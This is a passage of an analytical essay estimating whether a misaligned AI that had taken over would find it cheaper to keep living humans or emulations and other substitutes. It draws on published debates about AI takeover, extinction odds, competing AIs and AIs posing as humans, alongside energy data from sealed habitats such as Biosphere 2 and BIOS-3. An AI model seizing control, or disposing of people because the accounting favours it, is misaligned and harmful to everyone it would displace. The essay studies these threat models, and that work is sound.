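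A scan records how a brain is wired, but an emulation also requires data on how neurons respond and change. Binder estimates that learning the rules for how they change would cost about $100 million if a million laboratory measurements were enough, and $5 billion to $10 billion if it took a hundred million. He doesn't say which is more likely. Most of this would be a one-time expense, because people seem to differ more in their wiring than in these rules. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. He adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years.

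At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation costs more than its $4 billion scan after a little over eleven years. A thousand copies made from one scan would reach that total in about four days. An AI that wanted to keep everyone now alive would need a separate scan for each person.

The scan looks worse when measured in energy. If each of the 16,000 microscopes draws a kilowatt for a year, which is a guess, the scan would use as much energy as one person gets from food in 160,000 years. Even an emulation that needed no power would have to run for that long to save as much energy as the scan used, or for 160 years if a thousand copies shared one scan. An AI planning for millions of years could still find this worthwhile.

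The scan also destroys the brain, so if it misses a protein that turns out to matter, nobody can rescan the brain. Binder would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first. He thinks the whole process would take at least about six months, and quite possibly more than a year, even with superintelligent help. Until then, the AI would have to keep its humans alive in the ordinary way, or at least preserve their brains.

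### Learning, hormones and chemistry

The synapses in the original model strengthen and weaken for a few seconds at a time but never change permanently. Binder compares this to an artificial neural network with frozen weights. The model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory. Binder's chip count allows for learning by doubling the computation and computer memory, but nobody knows the rules that synapses follow over hours and days, so the doubling is only a guess at what those rules would require.

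Some evidence suggests that the brain's learning rules depend on fine chemical detail. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects people's style of thinking, and losing sleep disrupts memory storage through processes that involve making new proteins. Existing models of learning have no inputs for drugs, hormones or sleep. The brain's moment-to-moment signalling seems sturdier, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Binder therefore expects that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be coherent and recognizable but would drift away from the original, much as long-term use of a drug can change a person.

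Simulating the brain's chemistry directly would be infeasible with current methods. Binder cites a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues of one set of reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse usually sits. Simulating about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds took about 2,400 hours of work by one processor core. Doing the same for every synapse in a brain, in real time, would take about 1.5 × 10^20 cores. At one watt per core, they would use nearly 900 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

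Binder doesn't think an emulation has to do this. He would use molecular simulations, or experiments on neurons grown in a dish, to find the rules once, and then run a simplified version of them that takes much less computation. That is a reasonable hope because you can often describe a biological process well with a few well-chosen quantities, without tracking each molecule. But if faithful copies need more chemistry than he allows for, they would use more than the 14 MW.

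### Thagard's energy argument

Binder's estimate applies to one design on one kind of chip. The philosopher Paul Thagard offers a more general reason to doubt that a mind can move cheaply from a brain to a computer. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he disputes the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular material. Bostrom's simulation argument and the hope of surviving death by uploading one's mind both rely on that idea.

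Thagard argues that information processing depends on the material doing it, because real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on the material. He admits that this isn't strictly valid, since A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. One of his examples is Eliasmith and Stewart's estimate that a neural network the size of a human brain would draw half a gigawatt on conventional computers, which is 36 times Binder's figure and enough to power five million human bodies.

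Thagard also challenges a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which engineers replace a brain piece by piece with silicon parts that do the same jobs. Chalmers suggests that the person would behave as before and need not notice any change. Thagard objects that silicon parts are too large to fit among neurons, work on a different timescale and run on electricity rather than glucose.

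Defenders of substrate independence can accept all of these facts, because they claim that a computer could run a mind, even if it needed more than 20 W. Chalmers asks whether the mind would survive the replacement if someone carried it out, so the practical difficulty doesn't answer him. Thagard's point about speed is stronger, because an animal that thinks too slowly will miss its food or get eaten, and a slow copy of its mind couldn't do the same job. This would matter for an emulation that controlled a robot, but in a virtual world the computer can slow the surroundings to match.

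Bradford Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues more generally that proposed links between biology and consciousness tend not to settle whether an AI could be conscious. A law of nature that only things with biological states can be conscious would settle it, but the fact that an emulation uses more electricity would not. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is closer to Thagard's side, concluding that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path and becomes more plausible as machines grow more like brains or living things. If that is right, an AI that wanted conscious humans might reject emulations on ordinary chips, whatever they cost.

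So Thagard's argument is weak evidence that computers can't have minds, but it is directly relevant to how much energy those minds would use, because that depends on what a mind is made of. An AI looking for the satisfier that uses the least energy therefore has to consider the material. The argument also suggests why a digital copy might use more energy than the original. The currents in a neuron simply flow, but a computer has to perform hundreds of operations to calculate how they will change over the next ten-thousandth of a second.

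Some of his evidence points the other way, however. He describes TrueNorth, a neuromorphic IBM chip, whose circuits work somewhat like neurons and send signals only when needed. It has a million artificial neurons and draws 70 milliwatts, so 86,000 of these chips would provide 86 billion neurons for about 6,000 W, the power of 60 human bodies. TrueNorth's neurons are far simpler than Binder's and have fewer connections than real ones, so 6,000 W isn't an estimate for a faithful emulation. But it suggests that much of the 14 MW comes from using graphics chips for a job they weren't designed to do.

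### Better chips and better algorithms

The main weakness in the argument that emulations would cost more than living people is that it prices them on existing hardware. An AI that expected to keep its humans for millions of years would design chips for running them. Chips newer than the H100 are already on sale. About 7,000 Blackwell Ultra chips could hold the 2 petabytes in Binder's central case, although each draws more power than an H100.

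*Is the mind a program?* suggests that neuromorphic computers could be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors and graphics chips. If a faithful emulation got that full improvement, its power use would fall from 14 MW to 1,400 W, which is still 14 times what a living body uses. To match the body's 100 W, the whole machine, including its memory, would have to become 140,000 times as efficient.

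Better algorithms could also lower the cost. Binder considers distillation, or training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. It might save a lot, because the central estimate he cites for matching the brain's abilities, 10^15 FLOP/s, is 600 times lower than his figure for emulating it. But he says he couldn't usefully estimate the saving. He guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a tolerable cost, and is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories develop over months or years. The full emulation might have to live through those years to provide the training examples, at about $350 million for each year.

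Distillation also weakens the claim that a person has been copied. A network that learns only from someone's outward behaviour is a simulation, like the model trained on a diary, so its low price isn't evidence of what a faithful emulation would cost. Training a separate network on the spikes in each brain region would preserve more of how the original brain works. Binder thinks this could be fast and fairly cheap if the brain divides cleanly into regions, but nobody knows whether it does.

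## The case that the difference is too small to matter

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 W, more than two billion times what reaches the Earth. An AI that collected all of it could run emulations of everyone now alive, at Binder's figure of 14 MW each, on 3 parts in 10^10 of its supply. Feeding eight billion living bodies would take 2 parts in 10^15. For someone who earns $100,000 a year, the fraction needed for the emulations would equal three thousandths of a cent of annual income.

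On the third view, amounts this small decide nothing, and an AI would keep whichever kind of human it slightly preferred.

### A trillionth of everything

Christiano argues for this view in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* In that essay, Soares says that an indifferent AI would consume living things for their energy. Working from memory and without rechecking, he estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. Christiano calls that gain a rounding error. He thinks sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because industry growing as fast as possible would wreck their habitat. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

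He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole world. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could end up caring a little about the civilization that built it. He admits that a slight preference could also work against people, for example if the AI wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

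In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano and Soares argued about how likely an AI is to be even a little kind. Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth, and he finds it odd that Soares and Yudkowsky seem about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only known example of a smart mind, so he sees little reason to expect the next one to be a million times less kind.

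Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would choose that way. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. An AI might likewise prefer something close to helping humans over actually helping them.

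Most of this dispute concerns what the AI would want, but one remark by Christiano concerns cost, and a rough calculation supports it. Soares mentioned that an AI might store people's brain states and run them later. Christiano replied that the difference between that and ordinary survival matters if the AI's kindness amounts to a trillionth, but that at a billionth he doesn't think people have to die at all.

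### What a share of the Sun would buy

The figures in this table come from dividing a share of the Sun's output equally among eight billion people and comparing the total with the 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches the Earth. They are not published estimates.

| Share of the Sun's output | Total power | Power per person | Compared with the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 3.8 × 10^14 W | 48 kW | 450 times too little |
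| A ten-billionth | 3.8 × 10^16 W | 4.8 MW | about a fifth |
| A billionth | 3.8 × 10^17 W | 48 MW | 2.2 times as much |
| A millionth | 3.8 × 10^20 W | 48 GW | 2,200 times as much |

A trillionth of the Sun's output gives each person 480 times the power a body gets from food. That is ample for food energy and perhaps enough for built habitats with their own air and lighting, but the Earth would freeze if it received only that much. Leaving the Earth its natural sunlight takes just under half a billionth. An AI with a budget of a trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive only by moving them into such habitats. With a billionth, it could leave them where they are and still have more than half the budget left.

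Which substitutes the AI can use also depends on the size of its power budget. Emulations that need 14 MW each fit within a billionth of the Sun's output but not within a trillionth. With only a trillionth, the AI would have to keep living bodies in habitats or build far better computers. At a thousandth of a trillionth, each of eight billion people would get 48 W, which is less than half of what a living body needs but enough to run an emulation as efficient as a brain.

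So the gap between living people and substitutes that need less power decides whether people survive only if the AI sets aside enough power for eight billion substitutes but too little for eight billion living people. If a living person needs 10,000 W, the broader figure used earlier, and a substitute needs a thousandth of that, this range runs from about 2 × 10^-16 to 2 × 10^-13 of the Sun's output. Anything less is too little for either group, and anything more is enough for living people. Christiano's case in effect assumes that an AI that cares at all will set aside more than the top of that range. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes, discussed below, points out that the AI would need more resources if it also cared about other animals, because whales and chimpanzees are harder to move into shelters than people.

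All of this assumes that the AI has only one star. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects that AIs will probably keep humanity alive but permanently limit it to a tiny portion of the universe. He estimates that a civilization starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars, or one for every 20 people now alive.

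### The cost of delay

An AI would have to decide what to do with people long before it reached those stars. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates what share of AIs' eventual resources it would take to keep people. Preserving the Earth would take the most of the options he considers, probably less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (emulations) would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or even less.

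One commenter thought a thousandfold difference was implausibly small, since an AI could store people without running them, whereas living people need support for generation after generation. Greenblatt answered that upkeep matters very little, because nearly all of the resources the AI would lose come from the delay while it moves people into shelters or scans their brains. He thinks sheltering everyone would probably take less than a month, and sparing the Earth would probably slow the AI by less than a year. Giving humans a whole star a few decades later would use a far smaller share of all resources than either delay would.

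Delay loses galaxies because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. In the discussion of his essay, Nesov puts the loss at about one galaxy every few years. If "a few" means three, each year of delay loses 8 × 10^-11 of the 4 billion galaxies, and each month loses 7 × 10^-12. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of them could wait only about four days, whereas one willing to give up a billionth could wait 12 years. That agrees with Christiano's remark. Twelve years is enough time to spare the Earth, but four days may not be enough even to build shelters.

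Supporting eight billion people at 10,000 W each would take about 5 × 10^-34 of the output of all the stars in the reachable galaxies, if they were as bright as the Sun. Delaying settlement by one second would lose about 3 × 10^-18 of that output, which is 5 × 10^15 times as much. A patient AI that planned to settle every galaxy it could reach would therefore choose whichever option let its industry start sooner, however much power it used afterwards.

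Emulation may not be quicker than building shelters. A delay of six months, Binder's minimum for the first emulation, would lose six times as much at Nesov's rate as Greenblatt's month for building shelters. The AI could avoid most of that delay by preserving people's brains quickly and scanning them later. Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth for uploads seems to require something like this, since it would cover only about four days of delay.

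Nesov suggests that an AI might give up the least by digitizing everyone, then either running the copies or rebuilding people's bodies when it was more convenient. This would let it start using the Earth for industry at once. He adds that an AI willing to give up even less could skip digitization and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans until the new generation had a society of its own. Everyone now alive would die, but the AI would still achieve its goal if that goal was only for humans to exist at some point.

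The AI would also have to make this decision when its resources were scarcest. Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10^13 W of power, and a trillionth of that is 18 W, less than one brain needs. If an AI that had just taken over set aside only a trillionth of its current power for humans, it could not keep a single person alive. A patient AI might set aside a larger share because it expected to have far more power later. Greenblatt allows that an impatient one might not, if losing a month now mattered more to it than a millionth of everything it could eventually have.

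The Earth is also most useful to the AI at the beginning. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI's industry would start on Earth, where it could boil the oceans for cooling and turn matter into probes. Greenblatt answers that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause where necessary while it moved people into them, and then use up the rest of the planet.

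If AIs are competing, even a short delay could leave one far behind. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters. It would end up half the size of its rival, with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days can matter enormously to one side even if they hardly affect what the AIs get in total.

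If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt gives about an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would compensate them for it. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or never getting around to it, among other reasons. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction and an average death toll of about half of all people. He doesn't count someone as dead if they agreed to become an upload, or would accept it on reflection.

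He calls these low-effort notes, and he became somewhat more pessimistic in the comments, where he gives only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. That share would cover a little over a year of delay, enough to shelter people and perhaps to spare the Earth. He has more hope that others would pay the AIs to keep humans alive, which is much harder to assess.

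### Cheap things still need a reason

Yudkowsky attacks a cruder form of the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines asking an AI that is surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) to leave a hole for the Earth. The AI would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss doesn't give the AI a reason to leave the hole, just as Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it.

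Several commenters thought this was a poor example. One put Arnault's charitable giving at about $100 million, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to spare something for people in need would have been right. Another pointed out that the AI would have to spare only one Earth, whereas Arnault would need more than $600 billion to give everybody $77. The reply was that if the AI gave humans a planet, every earlier generation of AI might want one too.

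Yudkowsky was only answering people who expect an AI with no concern for humans to leave them alone because the solar system is so large. He says an AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system, because 800 GW would be enough to power everyone's bodies. He and Christiano therefore agree that keeping people alive would take few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would want to do it.

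Yudkowsky and Soares use the same 800 GW figure in the supplement, where they compare humans to a pile of 41 stones, which you could easily keep in your house but almost certainly don't. They also explain why the AI would give up more than the light passing through the hole in the Dyson sphere. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap wouldn't naturally stay between the Earth and the Sun. Heat from the collectors would also cook the planet unless the AI directed it elsewhere.

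They also say that the AI would spend the 800 GW on people only if it cared about the result more than "every other thing it could achieve" with that power, which requires much more than caring a little. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. That person doesn't spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Similarly, an AI that chose the best use for each galaxy separately might never choose humans, even if it liked them.

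Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however large that amount was. He thinks most people care about others in this way, since they wouldn't kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. His example shows that such minds are possible, but not that training would produce one.

A sacrifice can be a tiny share of all resources and still be enormous in absolute terms. Another commenter assumes that a living person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting matter, or 8,000 kg for someone who weighs 80 kg. At 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, the commenter's suggested figure for advanced computers, that matter could perform about 10^39 operations per second. All the computers in the world today would need about 3 billion years to do what it could do in one second. An AI that valued each operation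 equally would not consider that loss negligible.

### A fixed number or as many as possible

Whether an AI can ignore the difference in energy use depends on whether it wants a fixed number of humans or as many as possible. Suppose again that a living person needs 10,000 W and a substitute needs 10 W, a 1,000-fold difference.

| What the AI wants | With living people | With substitutes | Effect of the gap |
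|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion humans | 8 × 10^13 W | 8 × 10^10 W | saves 2 × 10^-13 of the Sun's output |
| As many as a trillionth of the Sun can support | 38 billion | 38 trillion | 1,000 times as many |
| As many as a millionth of the Sun can support | 3.8 × 10^16 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 1,000 times as many |

The saving in the first row corresponds to about $21 a year for the entire world economy. An AI might decide that so small a saving isn't worth the trouble. With the microscopes described earlier, each brain scan would use as much energy as the substitute would save in 1,600 years. A slight preference for people as they are could also outweigh the saving.

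But the AI would still have a reason to take the saving, however small, if it had another use for the energy and didn't care which kind of human it kept. The power saved, about 8 × 10^13 W, is more than four times what humanity uses today. So the small size of the saving would protect living people only if the AI had some other reason to keep them, such as the resources needed to switch or a preference for people who already exist.

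An AI that wants as many humans as possible can't ignore the gap, however much power it has. The second and third budgets differ by a factor of a million, but in both, substitutes would make the population 1,000 times larger. Even if substitutes used only 1 percent less power than living people, a trillionth of the Sun's output would support nearly 400 million more substitutes than living people. Keeping the present eight billion people alive would mean giving up about eight trillion substitutes, whether the AI had a trillionth of the Sun's output or a millionth.

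Such an AI would also keep looking for substitutes that used less energy. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes asks whether a fake that takes few resources might satisfy an AI's preference for humans, as a plush toy can satisfy someone who wants a pet. If the AI counted a simplified human that ran on a hundredth of a watt, it could increase their number by another factor of a thousand, and it would go on simplifying them until it reached something it no longer counted as human.

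## What it takes to keep a living person alive

The comparisons so far have used two figures for a living person's upkeep. One is 100 W, the energy in a person's food. The other is 10,000 W, a round allowance for growing that food and for everything else a body needs. Other figures are also reasonable. Depending on what you count, one living person needs anything from 20 W to 22 million watts.

### From one brain to a share of the planet

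The lowest figure counts only the brain. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* estimates that it needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 W. Oxygen use gives a similar figure. According to *Synapses*, an adult at rest consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and the brain uses 49 of them. Burning food with a litre of oxygen releases about 20,000 joules, so the resting body runs on about 83 W and the brain on about 16 W. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives only 12 W for the brain. These differences hardly matter here, because keeping a brain alive also takes energy for a heart, lungs and a gut.

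Ordinary daily activity raises the body's power use to the 97 W worked out earlier, and more active people need more. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) lists 1,283 grams of oxygen among the daily needs of each crew member in a sealed Siberian habitat. Burning food with that much oxygen each day would release an average of about 210 W.

People also use energy outside their bodies, for heating, transport, factories and tractors. Humanity uses 1.8 × 10^13 W, or 2,250 W for each of eight billion people. This average excludes the sunlight that grows the food, and use per person differs greatly between rich and poor countries.

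We can estimate that sunlight from crop yields. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) gives worldwide average yields for nine staple crops. The table uses five of them to calculate how much land would supply 2,000 kilocalories a day for a year. The calculation assumes that each square metre receives 1,500 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, an average of 171 W.

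| Crop | Yield per m² per year | Land for one diet | Sunlight on that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 1,010 kcal | 720 m² | 124 kW |
| Wheat | 1,390 kcal | 530 m² | 90 kW |
| Potatoes | 1,680 kcal | 430 m² | 74 kW |
| Maize | 2,640 kcal | 280 m² | 47 kW |
| Sugar beet | 4,520 kcal | 160 m² | 28 kW |

By this estimate, wheat grain stores about a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that falls on the field. Photosynthesis can use only about half of that energy and loses most of that half. Much of the year's light also falls on bare soil or seedlings, and people can't eat most of the plant.

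Raising animals for meat loses far more energy. In figures cited by Salisbury and colleagues, the share of feed energy that ends up in meat is 2.3 to 2.9 percent for lamb and beef and reaches 19 percent for turkey. If a quarter of the 2,000 kilocalories comes from maize-fed beef, at 2.9 percent, and the rest from wheat, the diet takes about 2,800 m² of land and 475 kW of sunlight. With turkey instead of beef, it takes about 760 m² and 130 kW.

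Actual farming uses more land per person than any of these diets requires. Leger and colleagues report that food production occupies more than a third of the Earth's land surface, which is at least 6,200 m² per living person. Much of it is pasture. At the same average sunlight, each person's share receives about 1 MW.

The highest figure includes all 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 22 MW for each of eight billion people.

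| What the figure counts | Power per person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The brain | 20 W | The body that keeps the brain alive |
| The body | 100 W | Growing the food, shelter, tools |
| Energy that people use | 2,250 W | Sunlight on crops |
| Sunlight for a wheat diet | 90 kW | Other foods, rain, a stable climate |
| Sunlight on today's farmland | about 1 MW | Forests, oceans, weather |
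| An equal share of the Earth's sunlight | 22 MW | Fuels and nuclear power |

These figures span about six orders of magnitude, so the choice of figure can determine whether an emulation appears to use more or less power than a living person. Binder's emulation on neuromorphic chips, at the 1,400 W worked out earlier, would use more than a human body needs but less than the average person uses today. Even Binder's original 14 MW is less than one person's share of the Earth's sunlight.

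But the 14 MW is electricity, and generating it with the solar panels assumed earlier takes 70 MW of sunlight. Solar farms on the ground are less efficient. Leger and colleagues studied 628 of them and found that the median site turned only 4.9 percent of the sunlight on its land into electricity, partly because of the gaps between panels. At that rate, the emulation would need about 290 MW of sunlight.

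The larger figures are also averages, so they can mislead an AI about how much it would save. If one person died and nobody else changed anything, the Sun would still warm the oceans, and the AI would gain a wheat field rather than 22 MW. It could gain the whole 1.7 × 10^17 W only by giving up the Earth as a home for everyone. So 22 MW is the relevant figure for an AI deciding whether to keep the planet habitable. If the AI will preserve the planet anyway and is deciding how many people to keep on it, 90 kW of sunlight plus 2,250 W of other energy is a closer estimate.

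### Sealed habitats

An AI that wanted the Earth for something else could move people into habitats that supply their own air and food. Several groups have tried to build such habitats, but all of them did so on Earth and used outside power.

The largest was Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass and steel building in Arizona. Its designers wanted it to supply all the food for eight people for two years and to recycle all their water and waste, according to Allen and Nelson (1999). The crew went in on 26 September 1991. Their 2,500 m² farm produced 83 percent of their food, and they were constantly hungry, especially in the first year. On average they lost 16 percent of their body weight before regaining some of it.

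The air was a more serious problem. Oxygen fell from 20.9 percent to 14.5 percent in 16 months, equivalent to living at about 4,100 metres, and some of the crew developed fatigue and interrupted breathing during sleep. The managers pumped in more oxygen in January and August 1993. Microbes in the rich soil had used up oxygen and given off carbon dioxide. The plants should have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed some of it. After workers sealed the concrete, a second crew in 1994 grew all of its food and needed no extra oxygen, but a fight over the project's management helped end that mission after six months.

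Biosphere 2's *Energy and Water* puts annual electricity use at 6 million kilowatt-hours for the enclosure and 5 million for the plant that heats and cools it. That averages about 1,250 kW in total, or nearly 160 kW per person for a crew of eight. Sunlight through the glass adds as much as 7.5 MW. These figures are a poor guide to the minimum a person needs, because they describe the building's later use as a research station and much of the power goes to an artificial ocean and rainforest that don't feed anyone.

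BIOS-3, which opened in Krasnoyarsk in 1972, came closer to a minimum. It was an underground steel box 14 metres long and 9 metres wide, with at most 63 m² of crops under xenon lamps. Crews of two or three lived there for up to six months. Wheeler (2017), in *Agriculture for Space*, reports that the plants supplied all of the oxygen and up to 70 percent of the food. Meat came in through an airlock, and the crew dried and stored their faeces instead of returning them to the crops. A hydroelectric plant supplied about 400 kW, or 130 to 200 kW per person, and river water carried away the heat.

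In the 2010s, researchers at Beihang University in Beijing built the 160 m² Lunar Palace 1. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* describes a 105-day run with three people and 69 m² of crops. The plants could absorb the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men. A longer experiment began in May 2017 and lasted 370 days, with two crews of four taking turns (*Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*). No crew stayed longer than 200 days at a time. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* counts this as a successful demonstration of supplying four people with air, water and food for a year.

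The International Space Station avoids the hardest part, producing food, by bringing it from Earth. Machines on board recover water from urine and damp air, and make oxygen by splitting water with electricity. If the splitting is 70 percent efficient, making oxygen for a 100 W body takes about 180 W. Making one person's oxygen with algae would take far more, with early studies predicting 10 to 100 kW for lighting alone, according to Wheeler. But the algae might also serve as food, whereas a station has to bring in about 340 kg of dry food per person each year, at the rate Salisbury and colleagues give for BIOS-3.

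### Food under lamps and food from microbes

A habitat that grows its own food under lamps will use most of its power to do so. Wheeler reports that two of the plant rooms in BIOS-3 produced 37.4 kg of dry, edible food over two months in the 1970s. At 4 kilocalories per gram, that is an average of 120 W of food energy. The rooms' 40 lamps drew 240 kW, so the food contained one two-thousandth of the electrical energy used to grow it.

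Most of the loss came from the lamps. Judging by the brightness Salisbury and colleagues report, only 3 or 4 percent of the electricity reached the plants as usable light. Good LED lamps can now deliver at least half of it that way. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that one person's full diet needs 56 m² of crops and 8.5 kW of usable light, which LEDs could supply with about 17 kW of electricity.

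A very good grower might need half as much. Wheeler cites an estimate that full stands of crops in BIOS-3 turned 7 to 9 percent of usable light into plant matter. At 8 percent, and if people can eat a third of the plant, as in that two-month harvest, a 100 W diet takes about 4 kW of light and 8 kW of electricity.

Bacteria could do better still. In the process that Leger and colleagues analyse, electricity splits water, and bacteria use the hydrogen to turn carbon dioxide into more bacteria. The hydrogen holds about 70 percent of the energy in the electricity used to make it, and the bacteria keep about 32 percent of that. Roughly 30 percent of the total electricity goes to other jobs, such as capturing carbon dioxide and stirring the tanks. Finally, a filter keeps the protein, which holds about 55 percent of the energy in the bacteria, and removes the nucleic acids, because too much of them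 can give people gout. Multiplying these together:

*0.70 × 0.32 × 0.70 × 0.55 ≈ 0.086*

So 100 W of protein takes about 1,200 W of electricity.

| How the food is made | Electricity for one diet | Sunlight, with panels that convert a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Crops under BIOS-3's xenon lamps | 200 kW | 1 MW |
| Crops under LEDs, by Salisbury and colleagues' estimate | 17 kW | 85 kW |
| Crops under LEDs, with very good growing | 8 kW | 40 kW |
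| Bacteria, eating only the protein | 1.2 kW | 6 kW |

Growing crops under solar-powered LEDs takes about as much sunlight as growing wheat in a field. The solar panels and lamps lose energy, but growing all year in conditions that suit the plants offsets those losses. Using mirrors to send sunlight straight to the plants would avoid both losses and reduce the sunlight needed from 85 kW to about 19 kW.

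The last row describes a diet of protein alone, which people can't live on. Leger and colleagues assume only 80 grams of protein a day, which provides about a sixth of the energy a person needs. They mention bacteria that make the main fats in palm oil, but a full diet would also need sugars or starch. The figure of 1.2 kW assumes that someone finds a way to make the rest of the diet as efficiently as the protein. The efficiency of bacterial growth comes from laboratory experiments, not factories, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the equipment.

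With those caveats, Leger and colleagues calculate that a hectare of sunny land could supply protein for more than 500 people this way, compared with 40 from soybeans. The bacteria also don't need farmland. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* notes that this type of production can run in a closed system, as a habitat would require.

The 10,000 W allowance used earlier therefore suits a habitat with efficient lamps and very good growers, but is too high for one that makes food from bacteria. The 800 GW that Yudkowsky and Soares give for everyone alive counts only the energy in the food. Growing that food under LEDs, at 17 kW per person, would take 1.4 × 10^14 W, about 170 times as much. That is more than seven times humanity's present energy use, but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Making the food from bacteria would take about 10^13 W.

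### What the Earth does for free

A habitat that makes its own food largely supplies its own oxygen too, because any process that builds food out of carbon dioxide and water gives off about as much oxygen as a person uses to metabolize that food. The match isn't exact. People breathe out about 0.9 litres of carbon dioxide for each litre of oxygen they use, while starchy crops absorb about a litre for each litre of oxygen they release. The researchers at BIOS-3 brought these ratios closer together by growing chufa, a sedge with oily tubers. They also burned inedible straw, and each fire made carbon dioxide jump and oxygen drop.

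Each BIOS-3 crew member needed 13.1 kg of supplies a day, of which 10.8 kg was water. Plants make water fairly easy to recycle because they give off clean vapour that a cold surface can collect. The crew recycled their water and oxygen and grew most of their food inside, so they needed only about 0.6 kg of new supplies per person per day, less than 5 percent of the 13.1 kg total.

The last few percent are the hardest to eliminate. Salisbury and colleagues call materials that drop out of the cycle "deadlock substances". BIOS-3 retained only about a fifth of its minerals, and the rest left in ash, dried faeces and kitchen waste. Acid can recover many of them, but then the habitat needs a supply of acid. Salisbury and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable and any such system will always need topping up. An AI with mines could easily keep replacing what is lost.

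Every watt that enters a habitat ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat from its whole surface, but a habitat needs machinery to remove it. Biosphere 2's cooling demand can reach nearly 10 MW, and Greg Stanley and Associates (2020) say a power failure would have damaged the plants within 20 minutes. In space, a surface at room temperature radiates about 460 W per square metre, so a person who uses 17 kW of electricity needs about 37 m² of radiator.

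The Earth also has huge reserves. Its atmosphere is so large that one bad harvest barely changes the air, but in Biosphere 2 carbon dioxide typically swung by 600 parts per million in a single day. Microbes were also a worry in BIOS-3, where their numbers never stabilized and some kinds became more than a thousand times as common when the plants were unhealthy. Salisbury and colleagues nonetheless consider machines the weakest part of such a system, because a broken pump can't repair itself the way a few surviving algae can regrow a whole tank.

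The need for food, oxygen, water and cooling grows in proportion to the number of people, but the need for staff and radiation shielding grows more slowly. Nearly 100 researchers and staff worked on the BIOS project at one point, for crews of two or three, and a town of a thousand wouldn't need 300 times as many. A spherical habitat with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface, so each person's share of the shielding falls to a tenth. The amount of wall needed to hold in the air doesn't fall per person, because a larger sphere needs a proportionately thicker wall. With enough people, the cost per person approaches the cost of food and cooling.

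### What people lose at each step

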